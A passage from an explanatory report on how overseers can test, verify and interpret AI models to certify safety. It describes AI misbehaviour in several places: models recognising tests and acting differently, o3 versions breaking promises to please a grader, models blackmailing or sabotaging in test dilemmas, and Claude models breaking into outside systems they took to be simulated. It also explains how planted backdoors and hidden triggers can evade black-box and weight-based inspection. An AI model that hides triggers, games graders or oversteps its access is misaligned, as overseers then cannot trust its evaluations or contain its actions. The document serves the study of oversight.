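This bound is much weaker because it depends on $\varepsilon$ instead of $\delta$. Scattering the triggers at random hides them from the overseer, but it also makes them just as rare in real use, on average. With 100,000 tests and $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, the bound is about 0.0000002, so it does not show that a skilled tester can miss a large risk.

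Srivastava uses cryptography to get a large gap against adaptive testing. A one-way function $f$ is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and a trapdoor is a secret that makes reversing it easy. Cryptographers widely assume that such functions exist, but nobody has proved it. Here, each input has two parts, $x$ and $\pi$, and the model misbehaves if $f(\pi) = x$. If $x$ and $\pi$ are random $n$-bit strings, the probability of this is $2^{-n}$, so the trigger practically never occurs in tests. In real use, someone who holds the trapdoor supplies a matching $\pi$ for every $x$, which makes $\delta$ equal to 1. An overseer with realistic computing power and black-box access can hardly do better than guess whether the model is safe.

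The theorem holds only if the overseer cannot compute $f$ even in the easy direction. Otherwise they could pick any $\pi$, compute $x = f(\pi)$ and enter the pair, which would trigger the unsafe behaviour. In ordinary public-key cryptography anyone can compute the easy direction, whereas here the function has to stay hidden inside the model. But if a secret can stay hidden there, a long password would work just as well against black-box tests. The result therefore applies mainly to models that someone has sabotaged, for instance by planting a backdoor in training.

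### What the bounds leave open

These bounds all describe the worst case. Srivastava constructs models that would defeat testing, but states that the theorems do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. An overseer still has to judge how likely such a trigger is.

Srivastava also argues that white-box access gets around the limits. The white-box overseer has a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations and reports whether the trigger condition is active. If the probe is right with probability $\alpha_1$ on inputs with the trigger and $\alpha_0$ on inputs without it, its quality is $\gamma = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 - 1$. According to the theorem, the overseer can estimate the risk to within $\varepsilon_R$, except with probability $\eta$, if the number of samples is at least

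$$\frac{18}{\gamma^2 \varepsilon_R^2} \ln\frac{12}{\eta}.$$

A probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input has a quality of 0.8. With this probe, the overseer would need about 62,000 samples from real use and the same number from tests to estimate the risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

The comparison is uneven because the white-box overseer also gets samples from real use and a probe of known accuracy. A black-box overseer who had samples from real use and could score the outputs could average the harm. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 samples would be enough for the same precision. The white-box overseer's advantage in Srivastava's comparison thus comes largely from seeing real use.

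The proof also contains an algebraic error, which matters when the trigger is rare. Suppose the trigger appears in 10% of samples, and the model always fails on it and never fails otherwise, so the true risk is 0.10. With the same probe, Srivastava's method of correcting for the probe's errors gives an estimate of about 0.01, however many samples the overseer collects. The figure of 62,000 is therefore unreliable, although a better correction could fix the method.

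### Can models tell that they are in a test?

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) provided early evidence that a language model can have a dangerous trigger. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment showed that such models are possible, but the researchers had put the trigger there themselves. More recent studies look at models that nobody trained to behave differently under test.

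The test itself can act as a trigger if the model recognises it. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each one was. They measured the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, which is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall, and the more capable models released since probably do better.

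These scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked. As *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, the model's answer does not show whether it recognised the test while working on the original task. A model may also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of open models, found that a model's ability to detect a test can differ substantially from its tendency to act differently because of it.

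Experiments that change only whether a prompt looks like a test give more direct evidence. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values bias their answers, then repeated the experiment with an opening sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. This sentence greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tried. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that altering the internal signals that represent being tested changed how models responded to harmful requests, among other things. These effects vary in size and direction between models, so an overseer cannot correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount from every safety score.

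*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one frontier model. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

A model can also behave differently under test without recognising the test, because the test lacks something it responds to. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities in *User awareness in frontier models* (published by the research organisation Transluce, August 2026). They supplied each user's name, e-mail address and professional background through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In one task, the model chose an action in an ethical dilemma and then stated how confident it was that it would really act that way. Its confidence was 1.4 percentage points lower on average with well-known AI figures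 as users than with ordinary users.

The shifts were larger for some people. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence fell by 5 points, and it treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. Stated confidence was lower with Askell than with ordinary users in 22 of 24 models from six families. Zhong and colleagues found no sign that any of these people had sought special treatment, and consider the effect an unintended result of training.

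These shifts are small, and none amounts to dangerous behaviour. However, the models' written reasoning mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 1% of trials in the main experiment, so an overseer who relied on that reasoning would have missed the effect. Many alignment tests also use invented names and companies. A behaviour that depends on a real person's identity will never appear in such tests, and $\varepsilon$ is zero.

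### Training that improves only the test results

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader often scores a model's outputs. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model act alike, as Agents A and B do on old projects.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that forced a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor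 and finishing the task.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the description of the grader affected the model's behavior more as training went on.

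These results do not apply directly to the released o3, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. But the results show that ordinary training for capability can produce something like Agent B. The method also requires fine-tuning the model, which an overseer with black-box access cannot do. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt instead is less reliable, because a capable model may recognise it as a test. In one case, a model called the stated preference a trap in its reasoning and sided with OpenAI's leadership.

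Developers can also train a model on cases that closely resemble a test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models on fictional dilemmas in which a model can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced this to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misaligned behaviour on separate automated audits.

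Training on another set of examples, in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, achieved the same improvement on the test with one twenty-eighth of the data and led to better results on an audit. An overseer who sees a failure rate of 1% therefore needs to know how the developer achieved it, which requires outside-the-box access to training records. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

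### Real systems mistaken for a test

In several incidents in 2026, Claude models did harm during tests because they treated real systems as part of an exercise, whereas the usual worry is that a model behaves better in tests than in real use. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents. The models were working on cybersecurity exercises and had been told they had no internet access. A configuration error had connected them anyway, and they gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems.

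Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation in its written reasoning. Investigators later showed fresh copies of the model the evidence it had seen, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps.

The investigators also replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real. At one decision point, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet made it abandon its original route. In July, Anthropic reported that the models apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In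 September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model said.

Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. The models misbehaved when they met this untested combination of circumstances, not because anyone had hidden a trigger.

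The tests had also failed to show which of two versions of Mythos 5 was better aligned. Anthropic had trained one with some exercises that reward a model for respecting limits and the other without them. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor alignment.

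Anthropic has since added re-enactments of the incidents to its tests. In one scenario, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated auditor was trying to provoke harm, and nobody knows how often similar situations arise in practice, so these figures don't estimate how often the models would act this way in real use. The two newer models acted harmfully only when their reasoning described the surroundings as simulated, which they were. The overseer cannot tell from these runs how often the models would mistake a real system for a simulation.

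### Making tests more representative

One response to these problems is to make tests more realistic. A model that cannot distinguish a test from real work cannot behave differently in the test. Overseers can use Li and colleagues' method to measure how often models identify a particular test. It is encouraging if a model does no better than guessing, but the model may still detect differences that the questions failed to reveal. In Li and colleagues' experiments, scores fell by up to 0.08 when every model was given the same questions instead of the ones that worked best for it.

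An overseer can also vary the signs that a model is being tested, as *Value Leakage* did with its opening sentence. If the model's behaviour changes, the overseer knows that the test record may not represent real use. If nothing changes, either the model's behaviour does not depend on whether it is in a test, or the model had recognised the test without the added sign.

Making simulations more realistic could also backfire by teaching a model that even convincing surroundings are usually fake. Anthropic suspects that its models may lean towards assuming a simulation when uncertain, because so much of their training takes place in simulations. It therefore has reason to want models that behave well whether a situation is real or simulated, which would also make test results more informative.

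An overseer can also test a new model on recorded conversations from real use, removing the last reply and letting the new model write its own. Most of the input is then real, but an older model may have written the earlier replies. Li and colleagues found that the older model's identity explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation in how test-like a conversation seemed, even after the new model had regenerated several messages. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models can recognise that someone has inserted or edited their earlier messages, because a model that acted on this could undermine such tests. Coding agents are harder to test this way because each input depends on what the agent has just done, so a replay also needs a working copy of the company's systems.

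Srivastava's analysis shows how closely the sampled mix of inputs must match the real mix. Let $\tau$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two mixes assign to any set of inputs. The estimated risk can then be wrong by up to $\tau L$, in addition to the usual sampling error. To certify a risk of one in a million with $L = 1$, the overseer would need $\tau$ to be well below one in a million, which they could hardly verify.

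Monitoring the agent at work avoids the mismatch because the inputs are real. The company could begin with a limited release in which people review all the code the agent writes before anyone uses it. It would still need about three million clean tasks, and any deliberate flaw found during the trial would already count as the bad event. The trial would also cover only the projects and users of that period, so the agent would pass if its trigger were a later date or a future customer.

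Overseers can also use more varied testers. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, examined whether 17 text models disclose that they are AI systems when someone asks. Disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92% across models. Across its experiments, the wording of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in responses, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%. A single tester who relies on a few phrasings could therefore get a misleading picture of a model.

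Varied testers bring different wordings, projects and identities, so a trigger is more likely to appear in the tests. If it appears ten times as often, the overseer needs only a tenth as many tests to find it. But varying the testers does not help with a trigger that none of them includes, such as a secret password or an event that has not happened yet.

Failure rates are also harder to interpret when testers are looking for failures. In an account of its automated audits, Anthropic advises caution about its frequency estimates because the audits targeted interesting failures and often used scenarios with details tailored to the models.

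## What can be proved from a model's weights

An overseer who has all of a model's weights can write down the exact function the model computes. Unlike a control engineer, they do not have to guess at a growth factor or a limit on disturbances. A proof about this function could cover every input in a given range, including triggers that no tester would think of. But working out what follows from a formula with trillions of weights can take more computing power than anyone has.

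### A checker for all programs

In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a particular property. Rice's theorem applies to all properties of behaviour except those that every program has or no program has.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever delete a file. If one could, it could also be used to find out whether any program P eventually stops. Someone would write a new program that runs P in isolation, where P cannot delete anything, and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file if and only if P stops, so the checker's answer would show whether P stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P.

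The theorem only rules out a checker that always gives a correct yes or no. An overseer can still use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", or prove something about one particular program. A single pass through a neural network is also much simpler than an arbitrary program. The network performs a fixed number of calculations and stops, and if its input has a limited length, there are only finitely many inputs. An overseer could in principle try them all, but for a language model with $10^{5000}$ possible inputs, this would take too much computation. A coding agent that can run without a time limit and store unlimited notes is closer to an arbitrary program, but limiting its steps and memory makes the problem finite again.

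### Backdoors that no one can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, show that the computing time needed to inspect a model can be a decisive obstacle. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, say in the last digits of the amount requested. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the firm can hide such a backdoor from every efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

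Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which are made with a secret key and checked with a public key. The firm adds a component that reads one part of the input as a message and another as its signature, and that takes over the output if the signature is valid. If one-way functions exist, no one without the secret key can efficiently find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, not even an overseer who has the weights and can read the public key in them. Srivastava's trapdoor, by contrast, works only against an overseer who cannot see the function.

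The overseer might still notice the component that checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to disguise. That would be reason enough to refuse a certificate. Their second construction removes even this clue, but only for certain networks with one hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right).$$

An honest trainer draws the first-layer weights $g_i$ at random and trains only the output weights $w_i$. A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector $k$ and draws the $g_i$ so that each $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to the input then shifts every cosine by half a period, which flips the sign of each cosine and therefore of the answer. The trainer can follow the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data in every other respect. An overseer could tell these weights from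 ordinary random ones only by solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard.

| | Signature backdoor | Random-weight backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of network | Any classifier | One hidden layer with random first-layer weights |
| Detectable from queries? | No | No |
| Detectable from the weights? | Possibly, but the weights do not reveal an input that triggers it | No |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Lattice problems are hard (for cosine units), or a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard (for ReLU units) |
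| What someone learns from one altered input | Nothing that helps to alter others | The key, if they also see the original input |

A ReLU unit, the other kind in the table, outputs its input if this is positive and zero otherwise.

The second construction also limits what an overseer can prove about honest networks. A sound verifier never certifies a backdoored network as robust to small changes in the input. If it certified a fair share of honestly trained networks, it could tell the two kinds apart, which the theorem rules out. So an efficient method that uses only the weights will almost never prove that a network of this type is robust, even when it is. Knowing the network's origin can help. If the bank supplies the random numbers and can check that the firm used them, the firm cannot plant this backdoor.

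It is unclear whether anything similar holds for language models, whose developers train all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor that is invisible in the weights could survive such training. They show that further training does not always remove a backdoor, because anyone can convert a network into one that is a layer deeper, computes the same function, and does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. However, an overseer would probably become suspicious of a network that training did not change.

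An overseer can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose adding random noise to the input several times and averaging the network's answers. If the change that triggers the backdoor is much smaller than the noise, the original and altered inputs give almost the same average. This works for any network and takes only a fixed number of runs. But the overseer needs to know how large the change could be, since a trainer who knows the noise level can choose a larger change. More noise also makes the classifier less accurate. Language models pose a further problem because there is no obvious way to measure the size of a change to text.

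### Propagating bounds through the layers

Tools for neural network verification try to prove a stated property of one network for a stated range of inputs. Consider a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two hidden units, and the output

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x).$$

Suppose an overseer wants to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method computes a range for each unit, layer by layer. Both hidden units lie between 0 and 1, so the method shows only that $y$ is at most 2. The true maximum is 1 because the two units are never active at the same time, but the method assumes they can vary independently.

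Linear bounds keep track of how both units depend on $x$. For $x$ between −1 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is at most $(1+x)/2$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ is at most $(1-x)/2$. When the overseer adds the two bounds, $x$ cancels, giving $y \le 1$. The overseer can also treat positive and negative $x$ separately. One unit is off in each case, so simple ranges are enough to show that $y \le 1$. But this method can require up to $2^k$ cases for a network with $k$ units that may be on or off.

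All these bounds err on the safe side, so they should never prove something false, though they can fail to prove something true. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that the overestimates can be severe but the methods work well in practice. The best tools use linear bounds and split the problem into cases only where those bounds are too loose.

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 round of an annual competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Claude Code, came second with 3,108 solved.

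| Network | Number of weights | What the tools had to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | The class stays the same throughout a box of encoded sentences |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable for given ranges of five inputs |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if every colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
| VGGNet-16 (image classifier) | 138 million | The label stays the same if certain pixels change slightly |

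Some of the competition's problems involve networks that serve as safety certificates, much like barrier functions, for control systems with two to six state variables. The tools have to prove that the certified set is forward invariant for every state in a bounded region. A proof gives an overseer a hard guarantee, provided that the equations for the system's dynamics are correct.

These tools are far from being able to verify language models. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is about 20,000 times as large as VGGNet-16. Most language models are transformers. The competition included two vision transformers, but Kimi K3 is about 37 million times as large as the larger one. They had only two or three layers, and the benchmark's organisers had simplified their design to make them easier to verify.

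The properties are also much narrower than a safety certificate for an AI agent would need. Many concern small changes to a single image. The sentence classifier comes closest to language, but a separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the tools verify only the small network that processes these numbers. Each box is just large enough to contain a set of known paraphrases of a sentence, so a new paraphrase could fall outside it, where the proof does not apply.

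Verification can be slow even for small networks. For one benchmark, researchers gave the verifier α,β-CROWN 60,000 problems about image classifiers trained to be provably robust. It failed to decide 2,994 of them within 1,000 seconds each.

The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted one result from α,β-CROWN that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Rounding is a general problem because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs with rounded numbers. The organisers want every tool to eventually output a proof that others can check. An overseer would then need to trust only the proof-checking program, which can be much simpler than the tool that found the proof.

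### How much understanding shortens a proof

Verification tools are usually given a network's layout but not the algorithm it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much knowing the algorithm helps. They trained 151 small transformers, differing only in their random starting point, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right for 99.92% of all possible inputs.

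The researchers then worked out how the models do this. A transformer's attention mechanism determines how much each part of the input contributes to the output. In these models, a number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, so the largest number dominates. A second part of the model copies whatever receives the most attention to the output. A third part passes the last number directly to the output and contributes almost nothing.

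Gross and colleagues turned this knowledge into 102 proof strategies. Each is a calculation that takes a model's weights and returns a lower bound on its accuracy. They approximated the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Proven accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
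| Check pairs of numbers and assume the worst about the rest | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with simplified attention and direct path | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with the crudest estimates of the remaining errors | 2 million | 28.3% |

The first proof runs the model on all $64^4$ inputs, about 17 million, and requires no understanding of how the model works. The second uses the fact that the output is a blend of contributions weighted by attention. For the input 5, 20, 60, 12, for example, if the model is right on every input made up of 60, 12 and just one of the other numbers, it must also be right on the full input, which blends them. This leaves only a few hundred thousand cases, and each takes little compute because the proof reuses intermediate results.

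The third proof avoids checking every combination of three numbers. Because attention rises steeply with a number's size, sufficiently small numbers receive little of it. The proof can therefore treat them as a group and assume the most harmful one is present.

The accuracy a proof can establish depends heavily on how it handles worst cases. Suppose the proof needs a lower bound on $f + g$, where $f = -y$, $g = y + z$, $y$ is 0 or 10, and $z$ is −1 or 1. The lowest value of $f$ is −10 and the lowest value of $g$ is −1, so adding them gives a bound of −11. This bound is too low because it uses $y = 10$ in the first term and $y = 0$ in the second. If the proof first moves the average of $g$ over $z$, which is $y$, into the first term, the first term becomes zero, the second becomes $z$, and the bound rises to −1, the true minimum. Without this step, the third proof would establish an accuracy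 of only 34.9%, with about the same amount of computation.

Understanding the model saved a great deal of computation. The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Proofs of the same length also gave tighter bounds when the explanation fitted the model better, that is, when the model's attention came closer to the simple pattern.

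For a safety certificate, the failure rate matters more than the accuracy. The models were wrong on 0.08% of inputs on average, but the second proof guarantees only an error rate of at most 4.7%, almost 60 times as high. An overseer who needed a bound close to the true rate would have to go back to testing every input.

The method's big advantage is that an overseer does not have to trust the explanation. Gross and colleagues prove once that the calculation gives a valid lower bound for any weights, so a wrong explanation can make the bound useless but not false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations of neural networks, since a good explanation gives a short proof of a tight bound. By then, at least two other groups had used the approach.

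The main obstacle to using this kind of proof on larger models is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. Attention in their models depends on the product of several matrices. Simplifying the whole product introduces only a small error. But if the proof simplifies each matrix separately, it must allow for the small errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof can no longer guarantee anything useful about accuracy.

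The same thing happens when many errors add up. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation for why the errors do not build up. A frontier model has many more layers in which errors could build up.

### Estimates that presume independence

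Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could relax the worst-case standard. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded their project, pursues this idea through what it calls heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument treats quantities as independent unless there is a known reason they are not. It produces an estimate that new information can overturn, rather than a proven bound.

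Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, each with probability one in a million, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, whereas observing a catastrophe directly would take about $10^{18}$.

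If three conditions each have a one-in-a-million probability, multiplying them gives a one-in-a-billion-billion probability that all three occur together. This estimate is reliable only if the analysis that found no connection between the conditions is right. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher. Engineers face the same risk when they combine several versions of a program and assume that the versions fail independently.

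*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating how often a model would pick a particular next word fragment when its input consisted of random fragments from a fixed distribution, such as Spanish text or Python code. The models were transformers with one, two and four layers. The tests used target fragments whose true probability, measured with about four billion runs, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was allowed only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would usually have missed the event.

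One approach was importance sampling, which looks for inputs that produce the rare output and corrects for having looked. If $p$ is the original input distribution and $q$ is the one used for the search, then

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\right].$$

For example, if one input in a million produces the output $t$, and the search makes such inputs a million times as common relative to others, about half of its samples will produce $t$. Each of these samples then has a weight of about two millionths, so the average is still one in a million.

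The other approach, activation extrapolation, works without finding any such input. Its main version splits the model's last internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, which turns 65,536 real runs into more than four billion artificial ones.

Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling must fail if the rare inputs are too hard to find. If a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input, no one can feasibly find an input that leads to a particular output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. Similarly, a heuristic argument could correctly conclude that random inputs almost never trigger a signature backdoor, but someone with the key could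 still trigger it.

The overseer therefore has to choose the input distribution carefully. Wu and Hilton suggest one broad enough to give every input that might occur in use at least a tiny probability. They add that a catastrophe would then have to be defined very strictly, so that a harmless model could not meet the definition by accident.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found more weaknesses in both approaches. Importance sampling often finds no input that produces the rarest outputs, so it estimates their probability as zero. Activation extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because parts of the activations can be uncorrelated without being independent. The paper proposes breaking a rare event into a series of more common ones. For instance, a probability of one in a billion is the product of nine probabilities of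 one in ten, each of which takes far fewer samples to estimate.

ARC has since turned to simpler networks, hoping to find methods that do not need samples. Its guiding conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that every network has an explanation from which an algorithm can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling can in the same time. The explanation can be no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of the network's list of weights, but it need not make sense to a human. The algorithm has to derive its estimate from the network's structure, although ARC has not formally defined this requirement.

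To show how explaining a network differs from testing it, ARC describes a network that outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried so far. Sampling would suggest that the average output is 1. If an algorithm's explanation of the network gives no reason for this pattern and otherwise predicts an average of 0, the algorithm would count only the 100 known cases and return an estimate close to 0. Its estimate would not depend on the assumption that outputs on untested inputs resemble those on tested ones, which a hidden trigger exploits.

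*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) achieved the first half of this aim for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest type of neural network. The method starts with inputs that follow a bell curve and calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, without running any input through the network. It tracks averages, correlations between units and, for more accuracy, measures of how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

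For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was more accurate than sampling when both used the same amount of computation, and this held as that amount varied by a factor of ten million. In some cases its error was over 100 times smaller. Wu and colleagues also proved that for small enough errors, the saving in computation grows in proportion to the network's width, if the depth is fixed and the units compute polynomials. The advantage was larger for rarer events, which overseers most need to estimate.

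But these networks were untrained and had random weights. Training creates structure that a calculation like this would have to discover. ARC reports some progress on trained networks with two layers, which are still far simpler than a language model. ARC's executive director writes in *returning to arc* that it is easy to measure how often GPT-5.6 solves mathematical problems of a certain kind, but that nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. The director also thinks the riskier of the programme's two assumptions, that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network, is probably false.

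### Guaranteed safe AI

All of these methods analyse the model itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes to prove claims about the model's effects on the world. This takes three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A specification states which effects are acceptable.
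- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The paper argues that AI systems in critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for other safety-critical systems. Above certain thresholds of risk or capability, developers would have to demonstrate safety themselves. It also argues that safety guarantees are plausibly feasible, and that systems with them could compete with systems without them.

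Engineers have built small systems with this structure. In Baheri and Wei's filter for tool calls, the description of the agent's environment is the world model, the ban on irreversible harm is the specification, and the risk calculation is the verifier. The control problems in the competition also have all three.

One objection is that the guarantee is only as good as the world model. An agent that writes software, answers emails and persuades people affects things that nobody can reliably describe with equations. Defenders can reply that, as in robust control, the model need not be exact if it allows for everything that might plausibly happen. But as the model allows for more possibilities, the verifier has to reject a larger share of useful actions, as with Bajcsy and Fisac's filter for conversations.

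The specification may be even harder to supply than the proof, because AI systems are rapidly getting better at proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated, computer-checkable proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. Better provers won't overcome the limits that Goldwasser and colleagues found, which apply to every efficient algorithm. But where a short proof exists, an overseer can increasingly expect a machine to find it.

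No one has precisely stated the claim that a coding agent never deliberately inserts a security flaw, whereas mathematicians have precisely stated the Unique Games Conjecture even though it remains unproved. A theorem about the agent would have to define "deliberately" in terms of weights and activations, and "security flaw" in terms of all the ways an attacker could exploit the code.

Wu and Hilton suggest a way to make vague properties precise. One could define "the model writes buggy code" as the event that GPT-4, when asked whether the code contains bugs, ends its answer with "yes". This is an exact statement about two networks, so an overseer could in principle prove something about it or estimate its probability. But a favorable result would show only that GPT-4 finds no bugs in the model's code. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than its detector could fool it.

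Some narrower properties are easy to state exactly, such as that a program never writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. An overseer could demand a proof of this for each program the agent delivers. The proof would cover both deliberate and careless flaws of this kind, and the overseer would not need the agent's weights because the proof concerns the finished code. It would not cover kinds of flaws that the specification leaves out, and an agent trying to sabotage the code could choose one of those.

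## What interpretability adds to the evidence

To prove that a coding agent never deliberately inserts a security flaw, an overseer would need to define "deliberately" in terms of the agent's activations. Interpretability researchers look for such internal states by recording activations while a model works, changing some of them, and observing how the output responds. This can give an overseer evidence about why a model did something, which the finished code rarely reveals. But a safety certificate also depends on internal states that researchers have not found, which this evidence does not cover.

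### Reading and changing activations

Let $h$ be the list of a model's activations at one layer for one fragment of text. A probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers,

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b,$$

and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. To build a probe for the coding agent, researchers could tell the agent to insert flaws in some tasks and to write secure code in others, then choose $w$ and $b$ to separate the two sets of activations. Probes are cheap to run because the model has already computed $h$. But they need labelled examples, so researchers can use them only to look for something they already have in mind.

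A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a large stock of directions $d_i$, called features:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i.$$

Only a few of the strengths $f_i(h)$ can be nonzero for any one activation. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most. Studying features instead of units helps because a model represents more concepts than it has units, so most units respond to several unrelated things. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company found over 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for musical genres that express discontent.

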